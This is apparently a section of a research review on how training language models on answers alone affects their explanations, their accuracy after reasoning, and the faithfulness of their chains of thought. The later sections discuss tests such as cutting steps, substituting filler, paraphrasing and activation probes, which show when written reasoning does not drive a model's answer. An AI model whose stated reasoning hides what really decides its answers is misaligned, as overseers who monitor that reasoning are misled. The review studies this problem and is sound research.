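The judge gave all five verdicts in one reply, so its impression on one criterion may have influenced its verdicts on the others, a bias known as the halo effect. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. Human raters show the effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judge models that scored essays, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between scores on different criteria after accounting for real differences between the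 essays. On two sets of essays where models and people used the same scoring scheme, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. The five verdicts therefore provide less evidence than five independent ones would, but a panel of people might not have done better.

### Label-only training in other experiments

The nearest thing to a replication comes from Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3-12B on labels alone, using tables of data turned into text. The models had to predict whether a loan applicant would default, what kind of job a user of the dating site OkCupid had, and the price of a diamond. The Llama and Gemma models improved on all three tasks. Qwen3-8B predicted diamond prices better but did slightly worse on the other two tasks, so label-only training doesn't always improve even accuracy.

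When Liang and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models to explain their predictions, the models often produced malformed text or just another label. The explanations they did write were shallow. Gemma 3-12B, for instance, misclassified a person with a non-technical job as a student. Its explanation cited the profile's mention of a master's programme, confusing having studied with being a student, and added that age, sex and location mattered less.

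Asking that model to explain its answers also lowered its macro-F1 on the job task from 58.7 to 49.0, slightly below the 50.3 it had scored before any fine-tuning. The models of Villa-Arenas and colleagues, however, gained accuracy while explaining. Training on the full wording of the options may have kept them closer to ordinary writing, or multiple-choice questions may be closer to what these models already handle well. No experiment has compared these two explanations.

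Liang and colleagues extend the finding to other model families and to tasks outside the classroom, and the missing and malformed replies they report are what we would expect from displacement. However, they didn't use a judge model or count the failures, so "often" and "shallow" are their own impressions. Their paper also promotes a method for training on written rationales, which gives them a reason to stress the failure.

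Two other studies give less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *CLSGen* (2026) found that the quality of a language model's text began to fall as soon as fine-tuning for classification started. Later the model wrote meaningless text unrelated to the context. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), models' explanations became less accurate after fine-tuning to detect text written by language models. Qwen2-7B also got worse at detection, so that result may reflect a training run that went badly in general.

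### How well judge models agree with people

Three researchers from the original experiment later worked on a study that compared judge models with human readers. In that study, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined how self-explanations are affected by quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They recruited 48 native English speakers, each of whom rated 15 explanations from Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. At least two people rated the explanations from each version of a model. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for explanations in prose (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

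The human raters generally preferred the explanations from the full-precision models. The judge models mostly agreed with one another, but their agreement with the human raters was weak, sometimes negative and never statistically significant. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that quantization changes explanations only slightly, and that judges may rely on surface features such as fluency and length when quality is nearly equal.

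If they are right, judges should do better where the differences are large. Some of the changes that Liang and colleagues describe are large enough for any judge to notice. The size of the change in the original experiment is less clear, because the net win rate doesn't measure it and half or more of the comparisons on three datasets were ties. Agreement between several judges wouldn't settle the question either, since the judges in the quantization study agreed with one another and still missed what people noticed.

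A small study of legal reasoning found the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three human annotators and three judge models graded reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the humans. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the humans disagreed so much, their average is an unreliable standard, and even a perfect judge could not have matched it closely. The judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the three ways of setting up the task consistently. This is somewhat reassuring for net win rates, which depend only on which explanation scores higher.

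In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judge models reached at best fair agreement with one legal expert on whether rationales were sufficient, but the estimates came from 30 documents and were too uncertain to rely on.

Judge models do better when the question is narrower. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people and a judge model read a rationale for a question about an image and tried to answer the question without seeing the image. The people and the judge agreed in 83.3% of 250 cases. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several judge models assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed closely with the people on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, but less closely on whether it was brief enough. Factual accuracy and coherence resemble the criteria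 on which judges did well. Clarity and depth depend more on taste, so I expect judges to be less reliable on them.

 

The wording of a judge's prompt also affects its scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small changes, such as replacing ordinary numerals with Roman ones, shifted the scores of every judge tested, although stronger judges' scores shifted less. In the experiment on answer-only training, the judge graded both models with the same prompt, so if it was simply too strict or too lenient, that would have affected both alike.

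Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows when such errors cancel and when they don't. Suppose a judge only passes or fails each explanation, and a share *θ* of a model's explanations are truly good. If the judge passes a fraction *q*₁ of the good ones and fails a fraction *q*₀ of the bad ones, the pass rate is

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

When *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same for both models, the gap in pass rates equals the true gap multiplied by *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.8, *J* is 0.7, so a true fall of 10 points is measured as a fall of 7. As long as *J* is positive, errors by the judge make a decline look smaller but don't produce one where none exists.

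Judge scores can show a change in explanation quality where there is none if the judge's error rates differ between the base and fine-tuned models. Suppose 70% of the explanations are good both before and after fine-tuning. For the base model, the judge passes 90% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones, so the pass rate is 69%. The fine-tuned model's good explanations are terser, and the judge passes only 75% of them, while still passing 20% of the bad ones. The pass rate drops to 58.5% even though quality hasn't changed.

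Fiedler found such a difference when using Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions. *J* was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, little better than guessing, for those from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on just one of them can reverse which model scores higher. The remedy is to have people rate a sample of explanations from each model, before and after fine-tuning, and to estimate the judge's errors separately for each sample.

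## Accuracy when the fine-tuned model reasons before answering

Accuracy after reasoning is easier to measure than explanation quality, because each question has a known answer and no judge model is needed. Lobo and colleagues (NAACL, April 2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered this accuracy for every combination of training and test datasets. Villa-Arenas and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, but its accuracy after explaining rose on all four of their datasets (by only 0.6 points on one of them).

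### Llama-3-8B on four sets of questions

Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in a short passage) and GSM8K. They tested every fine-tuned version on all three datasets and on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. They used one prompt to request the answer alone and another to request numbered steps followed by a final answer based on those steps.

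The GSM8K training data contained worked solutions, so only the MedQA and CosmosQA versions test answer-only fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the Llama versions after reasoning, with the change from the base model in brackets.

| Tested on | Base model | Fine-tuned on MedQA | Fine-tuned on CosmosQA | Fine-tuned on GSM8K, with worked steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 69.8 (−10.4) | 50.8 (−29.4) | 67.8 (−12.4) |
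| CosmosQA | 77.8 | 62.2 (−15.6) | 61.8 (−16.0) | 74.8 (−3.0) |
| MedQA | 64.2 | 57.4 (−6.8) | 16.0 (−48.2) | 51.8 (−12.4) |
| MedMCQA | 85.2 | 80.6 (−4.6) | 62.2 (−23.0) | 80.8 (−4.4) |

All 12 scores fell, by 15.5 points on average. The paper gives no margins of error, but every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test. With that many questions, chance alone could produce a difference of 5 or 6 points between two scores. Nine of the 12 drops are larger than that.

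The worst score was 16.0%, from the model fine-tuned on CosmosQA. Guessing would score about 20%, since the MedQA questions printed in the paper have five options. When the prompt asked only for the answer, the same model scored 50.1%, 2.9 points below the base model. It had therefore kept most of the medical knowledge it needed to choose an option, and asking it to reason first lowered its accuracy. The below-chance score also suggests that some replies ended without a usable answer, though Lobo and colleagues don't report how many.

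They attribute the decline to overfitting, which normally means that a model does well on its training questions and badly on new ones of the same kind. That doesn't describe the CosmosQA version very well, because its direct-answer accuracy on CosmosQA test questions rose from 83.6% to 90.0%. Any overfitting would have been to the form of the reply.

The two prompts may not have fully separated reasoning from direct answers. The base Llama model scored 50.7% on GSM8K with the answer-only prompt, which is high for a model of its size doing multi-step arithmetic without any working. GPT-3.5 scored 79.0% with that prompt and only 74.8% with the reasoning prompt. The base models may have been writing out some working with both prompts. If so, when Llama's answer-only score on GSM8K fell from 50.7% to 19.1% after training on MedQA, this could mean that the model had learned to leave out the working,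 as displacement predicts. The version trained on worked solutions scored 65.0% with one prompt and 67.8% with the other, as we would expect if it wrote similar solutions for both.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less

After the same three kinds of training, GPT-3.5's accuracy when it reasoned first fell by an average of 3.5 points. The only large fall was on GSM8K after training on MedQA, from 74.8% to 60.4%. The same training slightly raised its answer-only score on GSM8K, to 79.5%, so it could still solve the problems. GPT-4's accuracy when it reasoned first fell by an average of 0.2 points. Six of its scores rose and six fell, none by more than 2.8 points.

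Lobo and colleagues conjecture that larger models generalise better and so need smaller changes to their weights. The results fit this idea but don't test it well. The team fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's interface, so the training method differed along with the size of the model. The training also barely improved these models on the tasks they were trained on, so it probably did little damage elsewhere. With the answer-only prompt, GPT-4 gained 1.5 points on MedQA after training on MedQA, and 1.0 on CosmosQA after training on CosmosQA.

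Earlier small models did not always have much reasoning ability to lose in fine-tuning. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues observed that models with fewer than 100 billion weights did poorly at chain-of-thought reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. They added 1.84 million written rationales across 1,060 tasks because the Flan Collection, a set of tasks for teaching models to follow instructions, included only 9 with chains of thought. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already much better at chain-of-thought reasoning before further fine-tuning, and scored almost 30 points higher on GSM8K with the reasoning prompt than with the answer-only prompt.

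### Changing the rank of the adapter

The results above are for adapters of rank 16. Lobo and colleagues also trained Llama adapters of ranks 8 and 32. The table shows how many points each version lost in accuracy after reasoning, averaged over the four test sets.

| Fine-tuned on | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 14.3 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| CosmosQA | 33.0 | 29.2 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K, with worked steps | 16.4 | 8.1 | 21.2 |

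All 36 individual scores behind this table are below the base model's. Rank 16, the setting used in the main experiments, did the least damage for all three training sets, so the main results if anything understate the damage. The damage does not rise or fall steadily with rank. Lobo and colleagues chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each configuration, which may also contribute to the differences between columns.

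The answer-only scores were much less stable. As the rank of the CosmosQA adapter rose from 8 to 16 to 32, its answer-only score on GSM8K rose from 11.9% to 30.4% to 57.7%, while its score with reasoning stayed between 50.8% and 53.4%. All three versions seem to have been about equally able to solve the problems with written steps. The answer-only score may again have depended on how often each version wrote out some working anyway.

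### Ten steps that repeat the question

One example in the paper shows how the reasoning changed in the CosmosQA version. The model must choose among five diagnoses for a 45-year-old kindergarten teacher who wears contact lenses and has had a painful right eye with blurry vision for a day.

The fine-tuned model wrote ten numbered steps. Each one repeated that the patient had pain, blurry vision or both, and that this was serious and needed immediate attention. None mentioned the contact lenses, the man's job or any of the five diagnoses. The model then answered herpes zoster keratitis, an infection of the cornea by the virus that causes shingles.

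The base model's reasoning was more informative but flawed. In six steps, it discussed the patient's age, job, contact lenses and asthma. It then described an ulcer in a photograph that the question mentions but the prompt does not include, and concluded that the ulcer indicated herpes simplex keratitis. Its final answer was herpes zoster keratitis, which contradicts that conclusion.

Both models gave the same answer, so this question contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. The fine-tuned model kept to the requested format, which doesn't look like simple displacement. The steps it wrote had almost no content, as we would expect from drift.

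Another example shows how repetition could reduce accuracy. A trader buys wheat at $20 a bag, pays $2 a bag for transport, sells it at $30 a bag and makes a $400 profit. The base model calculated a profit of $8 a bag and answered 50 bags. A fine-tuned model left out the transport cost and got 40, then divided the total cost by the selling price to get 29. It kept repeating that the trader must have sold 29 bags and never reached a final answer. These are two selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how common such loops were.

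### Deciding whether to speak

Mendi and Bent used Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in switch for reasoning. They could therefore test the same weights with and without reasoning, relying less on how well the model follows a prompt.

The model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The assistant might speak because the group has accepted a wrong deadline, or because someone needs a definition or a source. The dataset has about 173,000 of these decision points from about 16,000 synthetic conversations. Mendi and Bent trained a LoRA adapter on the decision token alone and evaluated it on 400 decision points.

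Their main measure, macro-F1, averages one F1 score for speaking and one for silence. For speaking, the score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the times the model rightly spoke, *FP* the times it wrongly spoke and *FN* the times it wrongly stayed silent. The score for silence swaps the roles of the two decisions. The published error rates imply that speaking was right at 38 of the 400 points and silence at 362, which gives these counts:

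| Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) | F1, speaking | F1, silence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, reasoning off | 37 | 358 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.096 |
| Base, reasoning on | 16 | 84 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.536 |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning off | 35 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning on | 29 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.367 |

The base model was nearly useless without reasoning because it spoke almost every time. The fine-tuned model did best with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its macro-F1 was well below the base model's in the same setting.

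Most of the drop from 0.536 to 0.367 reflects the fine-tuned model speaking more readily. It spoke at 13 more of the moments that called for speaking, and at 142 more when it should have stayed silent. Averaging the shares of right decisions in the two kinds of moment allows for this, and gives 59% for the base model with reasoning and 57% for the fine-tuned one. That difference is negligible with only 38 moments that called for speaking. For some of their models, Mendi and Bent use a measure that doesn't depend on how readily the model speaks, but they don't report it for this one.

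With reasoning off, the same average for the fine-tuned model was 82%, and this difference between its two modes is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning had taught the model a good deal about when to speak, but nearly all of that benefit disappeared when the model reasoned first.

Qwen3-30B, a model four times as large, gave a partly different result. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.494 with reasoning. After training on the decision token, it scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it. Reasoning again made the fine-tuned model worse, but it still did better than the base model had with reasoning. This test used only 200 decision points, of which probably about 20 called for speaking, so the rise from 0.494 to 0.562 could easily be chance.

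Reasoning can also hurt performance on this task in models the researchers did not fine-tune. Asking GPT-5.1 to reason lowered its macro-F1 from 0.436 to 0.288, while GPT-4o improved from 0.462 to 0.501. A low score with reasoning is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that fine-tuning damaged a model. Judging the damage also requires knowing how much reasoning helped or hurt the same model before fine-tuning.

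### How accuracy after an explanation can rise

Fine-tuning can make a model better at choosing while making reasoning less useful to it, and accuracy after reasoning combines both effects. Let *D* be the accuracy of direct answers and *R* the accuracy after reasoning, so that *R* − *D* is the gain from reasoning. With 0 for before fine-tuning and 1 for after,

*R*₁ − *R*₀ = (*D*₁ − *D*₀) + [(*R*₁ − *D*₁) − (*R*₀ − *D*₀)].

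The first term is the improvement in direct answers, and the second is the change in the gain from reasoning. If direct answers improve enough, accuracy after reasoning rises even when the model has become less accurate with reasoning than without it. The table applies this breakdown to the answer-only runs that have all four numbers and were tested on the task they were trained on. For the Qwen models, it shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

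| Model and task | Direct, before → after | With reasoning, before → after | Gain from reasoning, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, CosmosQA | 83.6 → 90.0 | 77.8 → 61.8 | −5.8 → −28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 53.0 → 58.4 | 64.2 → 57.4 | +11.2 → −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, speaking | 9.6 → 62.0 | 53.6 → 36.7 | +44.0 → −25.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, speaking | 10.4 → 71.3 | 49.4 → 56.2 | +39.0 → −15.1 |

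In all four cases, the gain from reasoning fell and was negative after training. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose by 60.9 points without reasoning but only 6.8 points with it, so the gain from reasoning fell by 54.1 points. The Qwen models' large starting gains partly reflect their low accuracy without reasoning before training. For Llama, the number of test questions seems to differ between the scores with and without reasoning, so small gaps such as the −1.0 on MedQA mean little.

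On MedQA, the base model with reasoning scored 64.2%, higher than the fine-tuned model with or without reasoning. A developer who compared only direct answers would see a 5.4-point improvement from fine-tuning and miss that the base model was better when asked to think step by step.

Villa-Arenas and colleagues don't report accuracy for direct answers. On OpenBookQA, their fine-tuned model got 87.4% right after explaining. If it would have scored 92% by answering directly, explaining lowered its accuracy by almost 5 points, but if it would have scored 82%, explaining helped. The gain from reasoning could therefore have fallen even though accuracy rose, and their results aren't enough to determine whether it did.

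### What still separates the two Llama experiments

This accounting removes only part of the conflict. On questions from the dataset used for training, the Llama model of Lobo and colleagues lost 6.8 points after reasoning on MedQA and 16.0 on CosmosQA. That of Villa-Arenas and colleagues gained between 0.6 and 15.7. The two groups trained and tested in quite different ways:

| | Lobo and colleagues, MedQA and CosmosQA | Villa-Arenas and colleagues |
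|---|---|---|
| Training target | Answer without reasoning | Full wording of the correct option |
| Frozen weights | Compressed to 4 bits | No compression mentioned |
| Adapter rank | 8, 16 or 32 | 256 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Questions per update | 2 | 12 |
| Updates | About 10,200 and 23,000 | About 417 on AQuA-RAT |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 and 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Reasoning requested in the test | Numbered steps | An explanation before the choice |
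| Test questions | Same dataset and three others | Same dataset |

Different test questions may explain part of the conflict, since the two groups' main accuracy results have no dataset in common. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge ask short science questions that may need only a sentence or two of explanation. MedQA questions describe a patient's whole case, which gives a weakened chain of thought more chances to go wrong. But the choice of questions can't explain all of the conflict, because it remains when both groups test on the dataset they trained on.

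Compression is also unlikely to be the whole reason. Lobo and colleagues' base model was compressed too, and it still scored 80.2% on GSM8K with reasoning. Compression could still matter if it makes a model easier to damage during training. Testing this would require comparing the same training run with and without compression.

The amount of training looks like a more promising explanation. The CosmosQA run made about 55 times as many updates as the AQuA-RAT run and processed 46,000 questions, counting repeats, compared with 5,000, so any habit of answering without reasoning had far longer to form. But a longer run isn't always worse. The CosmosQA run did about three times as much damage as the MedQA run with a little over twice as many updates, and the MedQA run's learning rate was ten times higher.

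Training on the full text of the option may also have helped, but Villa-Arenas and colleagues didn't train a second model on option letters for comparison. Their test prompt may have been more forgiving too, because a model with little reasoning to offer can write one vague sentence and then choose an option. A request for numbered steps may instead lead it to keep writing, as in the ten steps about the painful eye.

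Neither paper isolates the effect of the training target, compression, the number of passes or the test prompt. Lobo and colleagues varied the rank, but only up to 32, so their runs give little evidence about rank 256. A direct test would be to train the same Llama model on both OpenBookQA and CosmosQA with each group's settings, and measure accuracy with and without reasoning. If accuracy fell on both datasets in the longer runs and on neither in the shorter ones, the settings would be responsible, and researchers could then change them one at a time.

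## Whether the stated reasoning still drives the answer

A model can write out its reasoning and get a question right without using it. To check for this, Lobo and colleagues altered the models' chains of thought and counted how often the answer stayed the same. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generally kept its answer more often when part of its reasoning was removed, which suggests that the reasoning had less effect on its answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little after training.

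The tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers developed them on an assistant model with 175 billion weights and had no independent way to see how it reached its answers. So each test can rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, but passing all of them doesn't prove it faithful.

### Cutting, filling and rewording the steps

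One MedQA question printed by Lobo and colleagues describes a 16-year-old girl who fell on her outstretched hand while playing basketball. Her wrist is swollen and tender, and the X-rays look normal. After fine-tuning on MedQA, GPT-3.5 gave four steps of reasoning. It listed the findings, identified a possible fracture of the scaphoid (a small bone in the wrist), noted that early X-rays can miss this fracture, and recommended a thumb cast with new X-rays in two weeks, which is one of the five answer options.

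In the early termination test, the researchers keep only the first few steps of the reasoning and ask the model for the answer. Given only the first step, the list of findings, the model still chose the cast. The researchers count the chain as faithful up to the first step at which the final answer appears, so here one of the four steps, or 25%, counts as faithful.

Filler substitution keeps the first reasoning steps but replaces the later ones with rows of dots. Lobo and colleagues used it to check whether the answer changed. Lanham and colleagues had used filler to test whether extra tokens alone give a model room for useful hidden computation, and they found no gain in accuracy.

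In a paraphrasing test, a model such as GPT-4 rewords the later steps of the reasoning without changing their content, and the fine-tuned model then answers from the reworded chain. If the answer stays the same, it probably depends more on the argument than on the wording.

In this version of the paraphrasing test, the model can copy the answer from the reworded chain. In the wrist example, the rewritten fourth step still recommends a thumb cast. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording only the beginning of the chain and letting the model write the rest again. They explain that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, so paraphrasing the whole chain would trivially produce the same answer.

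### Prediction match on 200 questions

All three tests use the same score. Let *c* be the original chain of thought for question *x*, *c*′ the altered one, and *a*(*x*, *c*) the answer that the model gives after reading *c*. Over a set of questions *X*, the prediction match is

*M* = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ 1[*a*(*x*, *c*′) = *a*(*x*, *c*)].

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200 questions before and after fine-tuning, and alters the second half of every chain. These invented counts would all point to a loss of faithfulness:

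| Change to the second half | Same answer before fine-tuning | Match before | Same answer after fine-tuning | Match after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 120 of 200 | 60% | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Replaced with dots | 110 of 200 | 55% | 144 of 200 | 72% |
| Paraphrased | 184 of 200 | 92% | 168 of 200 | 84% |

If the answer depends on the stated steps, removing them or replacing them with dots should often change it, so an answer that usually stays the same counts against faithfulness. Paraphrasing keeps the content of the steps, so the answer should stay the same, and a high match with the original answer counts in favour of faithfulness.

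The score doesn't account for correctness, so a wrong answer that stays the same counts as a match. The paraphrasing test also means little by itself, because a model whose answers didn't depend on its stated reasoning would keep its original answer to each of the 200 questions in every test, and so would score as perfectly faithful on the paraphrasing test.

### Llama changed and the GPT models barely did

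Lobo and colleagues altered the chains of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After they trained Llama on MedQA or CosmosQA, its answer generally stayed the same more often when they cut the chain short or substituted filler, and less often on average when they paraphrased it. All three changes suggest less faithful reasoning. In the text they report the direction of these changes but not their size, so it's unclear whether the shift was large enough to matter to a user.

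The Llama version trained on GSM8K, whose targets include worked solutions, was more likely to reason faithfully than the MedQA and CosmosQA versions. This would fit the idea that training on targets without reasoning makes a model's reasoning less faithful. But GSM8K also differs from the other datasets in subject and in how much reasoning it requires, and Lobo and colleagues attribute the loss of faithfulness to overfitting on questions that need only simple reasoning.

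With adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32, training on MedQA or CosmosQA made Llama's reasoning less faithful on the two medical test sets and CosmosQA. Because the result held at all three ranks, it is somewhat less likely to be a fluke of one training run.

The decrease in faithfulness was largely confined to Llama, one of the three models. The abstract reports an average decrease across four datasets, which a reader could easily take to mean that all three models declined.

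By this measure, GPT-4's reasoning may not have been very faithful even before fine-tuning. Both before and after fine-tuning, its answers matched those from the full chain at a fairly stable rate even when only a quarter of the steps remained, which suggests that many steps had little influence on the answer. On GSM8K, its chains often had only two steps, so few could be removed.

The Llama results are also harder to interpret together than separately. If the model had stopped using its reasoning, its answers should have matched more often in the paraphrasing test too. They matched less often, which suggests that the text still affected the answer, perhaps through its wording more than its argument. Alternatively, GPT-4's rewriting may have changed more than the style when the original was as repetitive as the ten steps about the painful eye.

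### When the answer survives because the question is easy

A model may keep its answer after losing half its reasoning because it could answer the question without any. In the wrist question, tenderness at the base of the thumb after a fall is a standard sign of a scaphoid fracture, so a model that knows this can choose the cast from the findings alone. This is a problem for the test because the later steps may still correctly explain why the cast is the right choice.

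Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks, which fits this objection. On OpenBookQA, reasoning raised their model's score from 82% to 84% and changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On the algebra problems of AQuA, reasoning raised the score from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time. In a separate experiment with sums, answers with and without reasoning matched more often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

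*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) suggests that capable models may already have the knowledge expressed in a chain of thought stored in their weights, and may use it without writing it down. The written steps would then resemble what the model does internally even though the answer doesn't depend on them. Cutting the steps and seeing whether the answer changes can't distinguish this from an explanation that the model made up after reaching its answer.

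They also found that a preference for certain option letters can inflate the match rate. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, whatever the reasoning contains. To correct for this, they divided the match rate by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74), while the raw score hardly did (*R*² = 0.025). They concluded that the score is a poor measure of faithfulness.

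However, the correction itself produces part of that correlation. A model that always picks A has a match of 1 and still picks A after the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always finds the right one of four options also has a match of 1, but the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 4. The warning about letter preferences still applies to the Llama results, because Lobo and colleagues don't report checking for them and training on answer options could easily create one.

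Fine-tuning can make the same questions easier for the model. Llama's direct answers did become more accurate on the dataset it was trained on, so some increase in match would be harmless. But easier questions can't explain why the CosmosQA version also reasoned less faithfully about MedQA questions, since its direct answers to those had become slightly less accurate.

The accuracy figures also limit how often the answers with and without reasoning can agree. If a model gets a share *D* of questions right without reasoning and a share *R* right with it, both answers are right, and therefore agree, on at least *D* + *R* − 1 of the questions. On at least |*D* − *R*| of them, exactly one answer is right, so the two differ. The table gives these limits for Llama. They are approximate because the two scores may come from slightly different sets of questions.

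| Llama version and test | Direct accuracy (%) | Accuracy after reasoning (%) | Answers agree on at least (%) | Answers differ on at least (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, CosmosQA | 83.6 | 77.8 | 61.4 | 5.8 |
| Trained on CosmosQA, same test | 90.0 | 61.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| Base, MedQA | 53.0 | 64.2 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Trained on MedQA, same test | 58.4 | 57.4 | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| Trained on CosmosQA, tested on MedQA | 50.1 | 16.0 | 0 | 34.1 |

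After Llama was trained on CosmosQA, asking it to reason changed its answer on at least 28% of CosmosQA questions and at least 34% of MedQA questions. Its reasoning, or at least the act of reasoning, clearly still affected its answers, mostly for the worse. The figures for the version trained on MedQA are too imprecise to show whether reasoning still affected its answers.

These limits and the rise in match after cutting can both be true, because the limits compare a full chain with no chain, while the early termination test always keeps at least a quarter of the steps. The ten repetitive steps about the painful eye show how both results can occur in one model. The first quarter of that chain contained everything the whole chain did, so cutting the rest would rarely change the answer, even if the first steps had already led the model astray.

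This kind of repetition raises the match because the later steps add nothing, which is a different fault from hiding the real reason for a choice. A count of repeated steps would help tell the two faults apart, but Lobo and colleagues don't provide one.

### Separating the content of reasoning from the act of reasoning

Cutting or replacing a model's chain of thought can also push the model into a different way of answering. Mendi and Bent could observe this directly because their base model spoke almost every time when reasoning was switched off. Any change that made the model behave as if reasoning were off would therefore alter many decisions, regardless of the content of the removed reasoning.

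Cutting the base model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions. Using neutral text of the same length instead changed 40.3%. Nearly all of the changes were from silence to speaking, as we would expect if the model was reverting to its behaviour without reasoning. The 27.7% figure alone therefore does not show that the missing half of the reasoning had determined those decisions.

Mendi and Bent use the 12.6-point difference between the two figures to estimate how much the content matters. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than filler did, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 7 × 10⁻⁸). The content of the base model's reasoning therefore had a real but modest influence. This reading assumes that the filler replaced the entire chain. Mendi and Bent say so in one place, but elsewhere they say it replaced only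 the removed half. In that case, the difference would mainly measure how much the filler itself disturbs the model.

Lanham and colleagues found that longer filler slightly lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, and suggest this may be because models rarely see long rows of dots in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single set of three dots, citing Zaman and Srivastava's finding that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. The filler prompt in Lobo and colleagues' paper has several rows of dots.

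A change of mode could distort the comparison of Llama before and after fine-tuning in either direction. Answer-only training gives a model practice in answering without reasoning, so losing half the chain may disturb it less than it disturbed the base model, and the match would then rise even if the content mattered as much as before. But if cutting the chain moved the CosmosQA version fully into its direct-answer mode, its match should have been low, because its direct and reasoned answers often differ. Comparing cut chains with filler of the same length, as Mendi and Bent did, would reduce this uncertainty. The published filler results don't allow this comparison because their filler comes after the same first steps that remain in the cut chains.

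The effect also varied between training runs. Mendi and Bent repeated their reinforcement learning for accuracy three times, and the difference between filler and cutting was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. They didn't run this test on the model they trained only on decisions, so their controls show how the method can mislead but don't measure how answer-only fine-tuning affected faithfulness.

### When the decision can be read from the activations

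Mendi and Bent also looked for the decision inside the model by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the decision from the model's activations at one layer. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen case of speaking a higher score than a randomly chosen case of silence. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for a useless probe to 1 for a perfect one.

| Model and moment | Probe on activations | Classifier using only the text of the prompt |
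|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on decisions, reasoning off, end of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |
| Base model, reasoning on, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Base model, reasoning on, after reasoning | 0.976 | – |

In the model trained on decisions, the answer was essentially fixed by the end of the prompt. The base model showed little sign of a decision at that point beyond what a reader could guess from the text. Its probe scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of its reasoning and rose only at the end.

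This result counts less against answer-only training than it may appear to, because Mendi and Bent probed the fine-tuned model only with reasoning off. In that setting, the decision is the very next token, so the activations should contain it. The probe shows that the model can decide without reasoning, as its training required, but not that it also decides in advance when reasoning is on.

The results suggest that the fine-tuned model often hasn't decided before it writes its reasoning, or that the reasoning changes its decision. Based on how often it spoke with and without written reasoning, at least 132 of its 400 decisions (33%) must have differed between the two modes. If the direct path had fixed the outcome regardless of what the model wrote, its decisions would have been nearly the same in both.

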